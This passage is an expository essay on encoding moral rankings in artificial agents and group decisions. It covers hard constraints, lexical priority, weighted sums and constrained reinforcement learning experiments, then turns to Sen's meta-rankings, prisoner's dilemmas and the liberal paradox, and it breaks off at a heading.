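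The hard constraint avoids that question because it needs no moral scores, and an inspector can check whether the vehicle obeyed it. But the designers must decide where to draw the line. If they also forbid driving slowly past the school, the vehicle takes the ring road, as it does under lexical priority. Wherever they draw the line, the vehicle ignores moral differences between the options above it, so it would accept a long delay to an ambulance for a slightly higher payoff.

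Lexical priority respects every moral difference and also needs no scores. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, use it to build a ranking of options from a ranking of criteria. They label how strongly each option promotes or harms each criterion, and compare options on the most important criteria first. Among equally important criteria, they compare the strongest labels first. They use this method so that many moderate benefits can't make up for one grave harm. The same procedure could produce the vehicle's moral ranking, with children's safety first and ambulances second. The drawback of lexical priority is that the smallest moral difference outweighs any payoff, as with the vehicle that stays parked.

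A weighted sum suits cases where people accept trade-offs, such as a little noise for a much quicker delivery. It also distinguishes grave wrongs from trivial ones. But it allows any act if the payoff is high enough. With the even scores and w = 2, the vehicle would not speed past the school for 10 units of payoff, but it would for 13.

### Priority when the moral ranking has gaps

Rossi suggested merging a CP-net for the moral order with a CP-net for an agent's preferences. The moral order would have priority, and preferences would decide only where they were consistent with it. She left open which properties the merged ordering should have, and it is not guaranteed to be transitive.

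The designers' partial ranking compares the two speeds on each road but not the roads themselves. If light traffic raises the payoff for driving fast on the ring road from 6 to 8, combining this ranking with payoffs produces a cycle in which each of three options loses to another. Driving slowly past the school beats driving fast past it on moral grounds. Driving fast past the school beats driving fast on the ring road on payoff (10 to 8). Driving fast on the ring road beats driving slowly past the school, also on payoff (8 to 7).

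The vehicle can avoid this cycle by taking the morally maximal option with the highest payoff. The maximal options are driving slowly past the school and driving fast on the ring road, so it takes the ring road. But if roadworks make it impossible to drive slowly past the school, no available option is morally better than driving fast past it, and the vehicle does that instead. These two choices violate condition α, like those of the guest with the last apple, though the vehicle follows no norm about menus. Designers who want to give the moral ranking priority without such reversals have to fill its gaps or have the vehicle keep a record of which options were available earlier.

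### Constraints that an agent learns from examples

Greene and colleagues wanted to combine several kinds of rule. Hard constraints would express basic ethical laws. Prioritised, context-dependent constraints would express common-sense morality, and an agent could override some of them when a bad action led to overall good. Chance constraints would limit the risk of breaking an ethical law. An agent that may break a rule for overall good needs to know how much good is enough, which w determines for the vehicle. For groups, Greene and colleagues proposed replacing the usual methods of combining preferences with "fusion", an operation that would keep agents' preferences consistent with their moral values and stop them from overriding ethical principles. They described what fusion should achieve but gave no formula for it.

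Their paper also suggested a layered agent that applies simple rules, makes limited calculations of costs and benefits, and learns when to trust its calculations. They based this on evidence that the human brain makes both kinds of judgement and then judges which to rely on.

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, built a working agent that learns its constraints from examples. In a teaching phase, it tries actions and a teacher tells it whether each was allowed. Afterwards the teacher is absent, and the agent receives only rewards. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

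σ × (predicted reward) + (1 − σ) × (predicted permissibility).

The designer chooses σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent considers only what it has learned about the constraints, and at 1 it considers only rewards. This is a weighted sum in which the constraint has weight w = (1 − σ)/σ relative to the reward, so σ = 0.25 corresponds to w = 3.

One experiment used film ratings. A hidden table specified which genres were suitable for each of seven age groups, and the reward was the rating a user would give. The researchers compared the agent with one that knew the constraints exactly and never broke them. The agents in the results below had seen 100,000 random examples. Regret is the average reward an agent missed by not making the best choice, so lower is better.

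| Agent | Average regret | Violations in 50,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Knows the constraints | 0.229 | 0 |

The agent with σ = 0.25 broke no constraints and had slightly lower regret than the agent that was given the constraints. That difference is probably noise, since the second agent's regret varied between 0.215 and 0.229 across the experiments even though it learned nothing from the examples. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced regret by only about 0.01 but increased violations 130-fold.

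The same value of σ can lead to very different violation rates in different tasks. In a second experiment, the agent chose doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the constraint was to give none to patients with two particular characteristics. The agent earned rewards only for prescribing the correct dose, so it gave up a chance of reward whenever it withheld the drug. With σ = 0.25 and 50,000 teaching examples, it made about 1,500 violations in 20,000 decisions, or 7.5%. The film agent stayed below 1% with the same σ and number of examples. A designer therefore can't choose a safe value of σ without knowing how often the constraints and the rewards conflict.

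*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to sequences of actions, using the video game Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating dots and, for short periods, by eating ghosts. The researchers treated eating ghosts as wrong and gave the agent 100 demonstrations of play that avoided it, with a random move 3% of the time. The agent inferred a set of rewards from these demonstrations and used them to learn a constrained policy. It also learned an ordinary policy that maximised the score. A third component selected which policy to follow at each moment, and a weight λ determined how much the constraint counted in that choice.

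On its own, the ordinary policy averaged 1,676 points per game. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. As λ increased from 0.215 to 0.22, the combined agent went from eating many ghosts to almost none. The vehicle's weighted sum jumps in the same way at w = 4/3. At moderate values of λ, the agent followed the ordinary policy until the ghosts became edible, then switched to the constrained one until the danger of eating them had passed. This switching is sensible because the two policies need a compromise only when a violation is possible. An observer can also see which policy the agent is following at any moment.

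Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this agent has no separate moral ranking. The rewards it inferred include a large penalty for eating ghosts, but also a penalty for losing the game and small rewards for winning and for eating dots. A low score might therefore mean that an action was wrong or just that it was bad play. In practice, an agent that adds such scores to its payoffs counts the payoffs twice.

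### Agents with several objectives

One way to keep moral value separate is to give an agent a list of rewards for each action, one for each objective. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls this a popular way to add a moral dimension to learning agents. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts instead with a ranking for each value, which orders sequences of states and actions by how well they align with that value. It considers only rankings that a list of rewards can reproduce. This leaves out the principle of treating like cases alike, unless the state records earlier decisions.

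A list of rewards doesn't specify how to choose when the objectives conflict. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) put the values in order of lexical priority, and the agent's behaviour changes with the order. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the vehicle's own objective.

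Knoks and Slavkovik think this design fits moral philosophy better than the Pac-Man agent does, but they object that a fixed order makes some values more important than others in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another case keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. Designers could answer this by letting the order depend on context, as Rossi's definition of an ethical theory does. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that achievement isn't a moral value, so placing it above one lets the agent put its own objective before morality. This is true, but designers may sometimes want that, since a vehicle that always put its passengers' comfort before arriving might never set off.

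Ordinary learning software needs a single reward. A weighted sum provides one, and it can often imitate lexical priority well enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method called ethical embedding, which combines several objectives into one while keeping the ethical ones first. In the vehicle example, any w above 4/3 gives the same choice as lexical priority. A large enough weight always exists when there are finitely many options, but how large it must be depends on the payoffs. If an urgent delivery raised the payoff for driving fast past the school to 100, w would have to exceed 31.

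Singh and colleagues compared four ways to train agents in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In their main test, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. An agent without moral training killed at least one in 95% of games and scored 37.1 on average. Each method could nearly eliminate the killing, but doing so lowered the score by 5 or 6 points. When the researchers plotted average score against average violations, all four methods fell on roughly the same curve.

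An average can hide how an agent distributes its violations. An agent that kills one creature in every game has the same average as one that kills ten in every tenth game. To control the number in each game, Singh and colleagues trained an agent with the utility

u = g(v)R − v,

where R is the game score and v is the number of violations. The factor g(v) is close to 1 if v is at most 1, and close to 0 if v is 2 or more. The score therefore counts almost in full until the second violation and for almost nothing after that. This is a form of lexical priority with a threshold, since staying within the budget comes first and the score matters only once the agent has done so. To turn u into rewards for separate steps, the researchers rewarded each change in its value and let the agent see its running totals.

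They compared this agent with one whose training limited violations to an average of 0.5 per game, and with another that used a weighted sum.

| Training method | Average score | Games with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

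The weighted-sum agent had by far the worst games, but it also scored higher and killed more often on average, so part of the difference reflects a more lenient setting. Comparing the other two agents is fairer because their scores were almost equal, and the difference between them was small. The difference was much larger in a second test, which counted cutting more than a set amount of wood as a violation. The agent with a budget for each game had more than one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for an agent with a limit on the average. But one of the three training runs failed in that test, and all the results come from a single game environment.

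The improvement came from the choice of rule, not from seeing the running totals. When the researchers gave the same totals to an agent that used a weighted sum, its worst games were about as bad as before. The choice of rule matters only for violations that good conduct in another game can't make up for. If the only concern is a long-run total, such as the electricity an agent uses, a limit on the average is enough.

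### Where the moral ranking enters a group decision

When several people decide together, whoever designs the system or makes the rules has to choose where morality enters the decision and how much it counts. Suppose seven residents vote on how the delivery vehicle should drive through their area. Four rank the options by payoff, two follow the moral ranking, and one prefers a slow trip past the school.

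| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fast past the school | Slow past the school | Fast on the ring road | Slow on the ring road |
| 2 | Fast on the ring road | Slow on the ring road | Slow past the school | Fast past the school |
| 1 | Slow past the school | Fast on the ring road | Slow on the ring road | Fast past the school |

The option with the most first choices wins. The moral ranking could act as an eighth voter, like the "dummy" agent that Greene and colleagues asked about. Alternatively, the rule against speeding past the school could remove that option from each ballot before the count or from the tally afterwards.

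| Where morality enters | Fast past the school | Slow past the school | Fast on the ring road | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one more voter | 4 | 1 | 3 | Fast past the school |
| As a filter on each ballot | removed | 5 | 2 | Slow past the school |
| As a filter on the result | removed | 1 | 2 | Fast on the ring road |

The same residents and the same moral ranking produce three different winners. If we counted the moral ranking as an extra voter, it would need three ballots to win 5 to 4, so the number of ballots plays the same role as w in the weighted sum.

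If the filter applies to the ballots, the votes of the four residents who wanted to drive fast past the school go to their second choice. Applying it to the tally discards those votes, so the ring road wins even though five of the seven residents would rather drive slowly past the school. Filtering the ballots seems fairer, since it forbids one option without ignoring the people who wanted it. The problem doesn't arise if the group compares options in pairs by majority, because removing one option doesn't affect the comparisons between the others. Driving slowly past the school then wins under either filter.

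Rossi's diagram of a moral group decision includes both an ethical ordering for each agent and shared ethical principles. The distinction matters when ballots are filtered. If each resident applied only their own moral views, and the four saw nothing wrong with speeding, fast driving past the school would still win. A filter based on shared principles, or one applied to the result, works whatever the residents believe. But the filter can't distinguish too finely between options. If the complete moral ranking had lexical priority on every ballot, all seven ballots would be identical and there would be no reason to vote.

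Rossi also proposed a test for voting methods: if one person adopts a more moral ranking, the group's choice should become more moral. Counting first choices fails this test. Suppose three residents want to drive fast past the school and four want to drive slowly past it, so the slow option wins. If two of the four adopt the moral ranking and vote for the ring road instead, the fast option wins with three votes to two for each of the others.

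People can also vote directly on moral questions, so that their ballots record moral judgements instead of personal wishes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) uses 18.3 million judgements from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 each. Visitors compared pairs of accidents in which an autonomous vehicle had to harm someone. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, combines these into a single model of society, and uses that model to choose between the accidents a vehicle could cause. It applies only when the vehicle has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do, so the law takes priority over the vote.

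The researchers proved that, for two standard models of society's preferences, the same option wins under a wide range of voting methods. These models give each option a typical utility and treat differences between voters as random variation around it. The option with the highest typical utility wins under any method that treats voters and options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support. This result makes the system fast and avoids a dispute over which voting method to use, but it depends on describing society with one set of typical utilities. The seven residents belong to groups with different priorities, and such a model would treat their disagreement as noise.

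Morality can also determine how a group combines its members' preferences. In Woodgate's *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences* (2023), people who share a heating system submit their preferences, and the system applies an ethical principle to reach a decision. In preliminary simulations, maximin, which favours whoever would be worst off, did best at maximising payoffs, while egalitarianism distributed resources more fairly. Choosing between the two principles requires a moral judgement beyond the residents' preferences about heating.

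## Sen's argument for ranking the rankings

A designer who adds moral limits to an agent's payoffs usually takes the payoffs as given. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) asked whether moral judgment also applies to the ranking that a person brings to a choice. His argument, first presented at a 1972 conference in Bristol, starts from a situation in which two people each choose the option they rank higher, yet both get a result they like less than another they could have had.

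### The prisoner's dilemma

In *Rationaliteit en moraal*, a Dutch study of Sen's argument, Schmidt and van der Veen (1976) describe a village with two shops, each of which can open for 40 or 55 hours a week. If both open for the same number of hours, each gets half the market. If one opens longer, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. Both shopkeepers care most about market share, but prefer the shorter week if their share is the same.

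C (for "cooperate") stands for opening 40 hours and D (for "defect") for opening 55. A shopkeeper's own choice is written first, so DC means that she opens for 55 hours and the other shopkeeper for 40. Each shopkeeper ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as DC, CC, DD, CD.

She does better by opening for 55 hours whatever the other shop does. Her market share rises from 50% to 60% if the other shop opens for 40 hours, and from 40% to 50% if it opens for 55. Game theorists therefore say that D dominates C. The other shopkeeper is in the same position, so both open for 55 hours and get their third-best outcome. Both would prefer CC, which gives them the same market share for 15 fewer hours of work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if neither confessed.

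A promise to close early doesn't help, because each shopkeeper gains by breaking it. A large enough fine would help, but Schmidt and van der Veen argue that this avoids the dilemma without solving it. The fine changes the outcomes, whereas the puzzle is about what people should do when nobody can enforce an agreement.

Sen thought such games showed a conflict between individual rationality and what is best for the group. The philosopher John Watkins, who commented on Sen's paper, denied that rational self-interest requires defection. In a passage that Schmidt and van der Veen quote, he argued that it gives the players no definite answer, because each would get stuck endlessly guessing what the other would do. But a shopkeeper with the ranking above doesn't have to guess, because 55 hours is better for her whatever the other does.

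### Three rankings of the same outcomes

Opening hours and market shares create a dilemma only for people who rank the outcomes in a certain way. Sen kept the outcomes fixed and considered two other rankings a moral person might have. Macintosh (1991) sets out all three rankings in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| Ranking | Best to worst | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Result if both hold it |
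|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | defect | defect | DD |
| Assurance game | CC, DC, DD, CD | cooperate | defect | CC or DD |
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | cooperate | cooperate | CC |

The assurance ranking reverses only the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. A shopkeeper who holds it would rather close early when her neighbour does than stay open and take the neighbour's customers, but she doesn't want to lose her own customers either. Her ranking has the same structure as the delivery vehicle's moral ranking, in which the better speed depends on the road. But the vehicle chose both the speed and the road, while she chooses only her own hours, so what she should do depends on what she expects her neighbour to do.

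Sen introduced the assurance game in 1967, in work on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that the game has two equilibria, one where everybody cooperates and one where everybody defects. In either, nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

The ranking doesn't determine how much assurance a player needs. Suppose the outcomes CC, DC, DD and CD have utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating has an expected utility of 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and defecting has 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so cooperating is better if p is above 0.5. If being the only one to close early would ruin the shopkeeper, so that CD has utility −7, the order of the outcomes is the same, but cooperating is better only if p is above 0.9.

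A shopkeeper with the other-regarding ranking opens for 40 hours whatever her neighbour does, so she needs no assurance that her neighbour will cooperate. She ranks outcomes first by whether she cooperates herself, and considers her neighbour's cooperation only to break ties.

### Acting as if one had a different ranking

People can benefit from either of these rankings without holding it. Suppose both shopkeepers still hold the prisoner's dilemma ranking, but each acts as if she held the other-regarding one. Both open for 40 hours and reach CC, which is second best by their own ranking. If they had acted on their own ranking, they would have reached DD, which is third best by that ranking. Acting as if they held the assurance ranking also leads them to CC, as long as each expects the other to cooperate.

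Sen concluded that a person's choices need not show what is best for her. Each of the two shop owners would gain 10% of the market by staying open longer, but an economist who saw them close early might think that neither would gain, because economists often infer preferences from choices.

Sen also thought people should encourage each other to hold one of the moral rankings, or at least to act as if they did, since both people do better when both act this way.

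### Why morality needs a ranking of rankings

If it matters which ranking people act on, we can ask which rankings are morally better. Sen therefore proposed defining a moral ordering on the rankings themselves, "not directly on the space of outcomes (or actions)". For the shops, one such ordering puts the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the prisoner's dilemma ranking last.

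This ordering can show partial improvement. A shopkeeper who used to exploit her neighbour's short hours, but now cooperates when she expects cooperation in return, has moved from the lowest ranking to the middle one. If we could only ask whether she held the most moral ranking, the answer would be no before and after the change. Sen rejected this "zero-one contrast" and wrote of "gradations of morality".

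People with different moral codes may order the three rankings differently. Someone who thinks that cooperating with an exploiter only encourages exploitation might put the assurance ranking first. The method doesn't settle this disagreement, but both sides can use it to state their views.

In Sen's view, judging between rankings is a task for morality, not rationality. This makes sense if rationality means choosing well by whatever ranking one has. A shopkeeper with the prisoner's dilemma ranking is then rational to defect, and one with the other-regarding ranking is rational to cooperate. Rationality in this sense gives no grounds for preferring either ranking.

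Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, discusses two conceptions of rationality that economists use. One requires only that a person's choices be consistent, which they can be under any of the three rankings. The other requires each choice to serve the person's own interests, which picks out one ranking to follow but doesn't compare the other two. A moral judge needs to compare them, because people often act on a compromise between morality and their other aims.

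### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* also explains why a person might act against her own welfare. According to Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes you feel ill. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. In its simplest form, commitment means choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than another available act.

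Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed the other's pleasure, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment.

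Economic models can easily accommodate sympathy, because a sympathetic person still does what is best for herself. Suppose a player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are 4 for DC, 3 for CC, 2 for DD and 1 for CD, and her welfare is her own payoff plus s times the other player's.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Welfare with sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 4 | 1 | 4 + s |
| CC | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3s |
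| DD | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2s |
| CD | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4s |

If s is above 0.5, sympathy makes cooperating better for her whatever the other player does, and the dilemma disappears. But her ranking matches the other-regarding one, Sen's most generous, only if she also puts CD above DC. That requires s to be above 1, so that she cares more about the other player's payoff than about her own. A committed player may have no sympathy at all, and cooperates even though defecting would be better for her.

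Commitment is hard to detect when duty and self-interest lead to the same choice. For these cases, Sen suggests a broader definition, under which an act that is best for the person still counts as commitment if she would have chosen it in some situation where it was not best for her. Other people can't easily check what she would have done, and she may not know either.

Sen thought that commitment rarely affects which groceries people buy but matters more for goods that everyone shares. Suppose a town asks its residents how much a new park is worth to them and charges them accordingly. Each resident saves money by giving a low figure, but if everyone does so, the town may reject a park that was worth building. Economists had designed payment schemes to make honesty profitable. Sen doubted the assumption behind them, that people always give whichever answer benefits them most. He made a similar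 point about work. No employer can supervise everything, so every economy relies partly on people's attitudes to their jobs.

### The meta-ranking

Sen objects to using one ranking for everything because of commitment. A committed person's choices differ from what is best for her, so no single ranking can represent both.

Harsanyi's division between personal and moral preferences gives a person two rankings, but Sen thought this was too few. A person may act against her own welfare out of loyalty to her neighbourhood or social class. Her choice then reflects neither her welfare nor an equal concern for everyone. Two rankings also cannot represent the judgement that one ranking is more ethical than a second but less ethical than a third.

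His remedy was the meta-ranking, which orders the set Y of all rankings of the possible actions. Sen illustrates it with four rankings.

- A orders actions by the person's welfare, including the effects of sympathy.
- B orders them by her welfare without those effects.
- C is the ranking on which she actually acts.
- M is the most moral ranking.

Suppose a woman has a neighbour in hospital, and can visit all day, visit for an hour, or stay at home. The four rankings might be as follows.

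| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: most moral | whole day | one hour | stay at home |
| C: actual choices | one hour | whole day | stay at home |
| A: welfare with sympathy | one hour | stay at home | whole day |
| B: welfare without sympathy | stay at home | one hour | whole day |

She visits for an hour, which is also best for her own welfare because she enjoys cheering her neighbour up. If the hospital moves him to another city, too far away for a short visit, she goes for the whole day, although she would be happier at home. Only this second choice reveals the difference between A and C.

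A moral code might put the four rankings in the order M, C, A, B. By that code, her sympathy is good, since A is above B, and her commitment is better still, since C is above A. A meta-ranking may be incomplete, and Sen expected many to be.

The rankings in Y don't have to come from different motives, and the standard for ordering them doesn't have to be moral. A meta-ranking can express a political programme, the interests of a class, or a wish to have different tastes, such as the wish to enjoy smoking less. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also discussed this last kind of second-order preference in 1974.

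One of Sen's examples uses a meta-ranking to measure the strength of preferences. Suppose you rank three holidays as Rome, Paris, Oslo, and he wants to know whether you prefer Rome to Paris more strongly than you prefer Paris to Oslo. He asks whether your ranking is closer to Paris, Rome, Oslo or to Rome, Oslo, Paris. If you say the second, swapping Paris and Oslo matters less to you than swapping Rome and Paris, so the difference in welfare between Paris and Oslo is smaller. By asking about rankings of rankings, and then rankings of those, he could measure the differences as precisely as he liked.

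These uses require more information than choices provide, since a person's choices reveal at most the ranking C. The rest has to come from introspection and asking people. Sen accepted this, and thought economists were wrong to treat choices as the only evidence.

Sen also used the meta-ranking to explain why people often cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma in experiments. Some game theorists had put this down to a lack of strategic sophistication, but Sen suggested that the players might be more sophisticated than the theory allowed. A player might ask which ranking she would like the other person to have, and then consider having that ranking herself or acting as if she did.

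### Macintosh's objections

Macintosh asks whether a rational person with the prisoner's dilemma ranking could follow Sen's advice. The table below shows the outcome she gets by acting on each ranking, assuming both players know which ranking the other acts on. Each entry is the outcome's place in her original ranking, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| She acts on | Other acts on prisoner's dilemma ranking | Other acts on assurance ranking | Other acts on other-regarding ranking |
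|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma ranking | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Assurance ranking | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Other-regarding ranking | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If she changes to the other-regarding ranking and the other player hasn't, he exploits her, and she gets her worst outcome instead of her third-best. If he has changed too, she would have done better to keep her old ranking and exploit him. Macintosh concludes that she can't rationally change. But his argument leaves out the middle column, where the other player is known to hold the assurance ranking. There she gets her second-best outcome if she is known to cooperate unconditionally, but her third-best if she keeps her original ranking.

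A player with the assurance ranking takes less risk, because she defects when she expects the other player to defect. Macintosh accepts that this ranking has an advantage over the original one when choices are public, since either of two people who hold it can get the other to cooperate by cooperating first. If choices are secret, he thinks each will need a reason to expect cooperation and neither will have one. Sen thought that knowing each other's rankings and rationality would give them enough assurance. Strictly speaking, Macintosh is right, because both players can know all this and still expect defection. But each knows that both rank CC highest, which is some reason to expect it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone.

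Another possibility is to act on the other-regarding ranking only with people who do the same. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended a disposition of this kind, and Macintosh raises the same problem for both proposals. Suppose the other shopkeeper sees that she has this disposition and commits to short hours. She would then gain by dropping the disposition and staying open late. If she is free to do so, he has no reason to trust her. If she has somehow made the disposition permanent, it forces her to cooperate but doesn't make cooperation rational.

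She might instead keep her ranking of outcomes and add a stronger preference for choosing like an other-regarding person. Macintosh replies that this gives her contradictory preferences, and that a person who ranks outcomes one way and actions another is "conflicted, not moral". "Cooperate with someone who cooperates" is just another description of CC, so when he writes out both sets of preferences as one list, CC comes both first and sixth, and CD both second and eighth.

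This objection works only if both rankings are preferences in the same sense. In Sen's framework, the woman with a neighbour in hospital can have one ranking for her welfare and another for her choices. She can say without contradiction that staying at home would be more pleasant and that she will go to the hospital, because Sen held that her reasons go beyond her own welfare. Macintosh would be right if the original ranking included everything she cared about, since she would then have no reason left to go.

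Macintosh thinks she should replace her ranking entirely. On his theory, it is irrational for a person to keep her current ranking if having a different one would better satisfy the current one. Rationality is therefore a basis for choosing between rankings, contrary to Sen's view, but the standard for each new ranking is the one the person already has. He describes a ranking that he thinks meets this standard. The person's strongest preference is to defect against anyone who is likely to defect and anyone who would cooperate or defect unconditionally. Below that, she prefers mutual cooperation and cooperating with people who share these priorities. Two people with this ranking cooperate even when their choices are secret. Macintosh acknowledges that people may not be able to change what they want by deciding to.

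Even if they could, this ranking would be a poor model of morality. A shopkeeper who adopted it would take customers from a neighbour because that neighbour could be relied on to close early. Under most moral codes it would rank below the other-regarding ranking, although on Macintosh's theory it is the rational one to adopt. This seems to support Sen's decision to separate the morality of a ranking from whether it benefits the person who adopts it.

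### Baier's objections and the question of upbringing

In *Rationality and morality* (1977), the philosopher Kurt Baier objected that changing the players' preferences doesn't remove the clash between individual rationality and the best result. In the case of the shops, for example, two people with the assurance ranking are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so their success doesn't show how people still in one should behave.

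Baier also argued that Sen's account of morality creates a new conflict, between rationality and what is best for the individual. In the table above, for example, a person who acts on the other-regarding ranking cooperates even with a defector. This is rational by that ranking but gives her the worst outcome by her original one. Sen could accept this, because commitment by definition may leave a person worse off. But he can promise each moral person a better result only if enough other people behave in the same way.

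The best reply on Sen's behalf is that he was asking how people should bring each other up. Macintosh says it is unclear whether Sen thought a rational person should change her ranking on her own, but that he did want people to encourage one another to change. A village deciding what to teach all its children only has to compare the cases in which everyone acts on the same ranking. If the children all learn the prisoner's dilemma ranking, they get their third-best outcome. They get their second-best if they all learn the other-regarding ranking, or if they all learn the assurance ranking and trust each other.

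This answers the objection that nobody gains by changing alone, but the problem may return when parents decide how to raise their children. If every other child learns to cooperate unconditionally, parents who care only about their child's payoff do best by raising a defector. The village therefore needs schools or customs that reach everyone, or parents who also care what kind of people their children become. The assurance ranking is less vulnerable. When its holders can recognise a defector, they defect in return, so he gets his third-best outcome instead of the second-best he could have had by cooperating. But they may stop cooperating if they lose confidence in each other, which people with the other-regarding ranking would not do.

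With more than two people, universal cooperation may not be the best result. Hammond gives the example of voting. An election needs enough voters, but beyond a certain point the benefit of another vote is smaller than the burden of casting it. Pellikaan and van der Veen (2009), in *Moral commitment and rational cooperation*, extended Sen's framework to environmental dilemmas, which usually involve many people.

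Suppose that a fraction g of a large population contributes to a shared project. Everyone receives 10g(2 − g), and each contributor gives up 4. Nobody gains by contributing, since one person has almost no effect on g. The average payoff is 10g(2 − g) − 4g, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 6 if everybody does. It is highest, at 6.4, when 80% contribute. Teaching everyone to always contribute is therefore much better than teaching nobody to, but slightly worse than teaching each person to contribute 80% of the time.

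Hammond adds that the right rule depends on how people who don't follow it behave. If half the population contributes only 70% of the time whatever they are taught, the other half should contribute 90% of the time to reach the same total. The people choosing the rule therefore need to know how the rest of the population behaves as well as which outcomes are best.

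## Second-order preferences in social choice, and the objections to them

The shopkeepers ranked outcomes by their own market shares and hours, but people also have preferences about one another's private lives. Sen (1970), in *The impossibility of a Paretian liberal*, proved that a group that counts these preferences along with the rest may have no consistent way to rank its options. He published his case for ranking rankings four years later, and in 1976 he offered a solution to the problem that depends on a person's preference about which of their own preferences should count.

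### The liberal paradox

Sen began with a common complaint about majority voting. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. He asked whether a group can protect such choices and also respect preferences that everyone shares.

Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long banned in Britain as obscene. The options are that Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

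| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

The options are that Prude reads the book (a), Lewd reads it (b) or nobody reads it (c). Three reasonable judgements together lead to a contradiction.

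1. The choice between a and c is about whether Prude reads a book, which is his own business. He prefers c, so society should rank c above a.
2. The choice between b and c is about whether Lewd reads a book. He prefers b, so society should rank b above c.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so society should rank a above b.

Society therefore ranks a above b, b above c and c above a, so whichever option it chooses, it ranks another higher. If Prude reads the book, he does so against his will. If nobody reads it, society has stopped Lewd from reading what he likes. If Lewd reads it, both men would rather Prude had.

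The general theorem concerns any rule that takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces a social ranking. Sen proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x strictly above y.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have at least one pair of options on which they are decisive. Society ranks that pair as they do, whichever way they rank it.
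- *A best option*: every set of options the group might face has a member that the social ranking puts at least as high as all the others.

The last condition is weaker than transitivity, so allowing a few inconsistent ties in the social ranking would not help. Minimal liberalism is also weak, since it protects only one choice for each of two people.

The proof has three cases. If two people are decisive on the same pair, the rule fails when they disagree about it. If their pairs share one option, the book example applies, provided that everyone else also prefers a to b. If their pairs share no option, the first person decides between w and x, and the second between y and z. Suppose the first ranks the options z, w, x, y, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The social ranking must then place w above x, as the first person prefers, and y above z, as the second prefers. Both prefer x to y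 and z to w, so if everyone else agrees with them on those two pairs, the social ranking cycles through all four options.

The third case can contain a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours can each paint their own house a colour they love or one they hate, and each cares most that the other's house is a colour the other hates. If D stands for choosing the loved colour and C for choosing the hated one, both have the shopkeepers' ranking of DC, CC, DD, CD. When each exercises the right to choose, they get DD, although both prefer CC.

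### Preferences that their owner does not want counted

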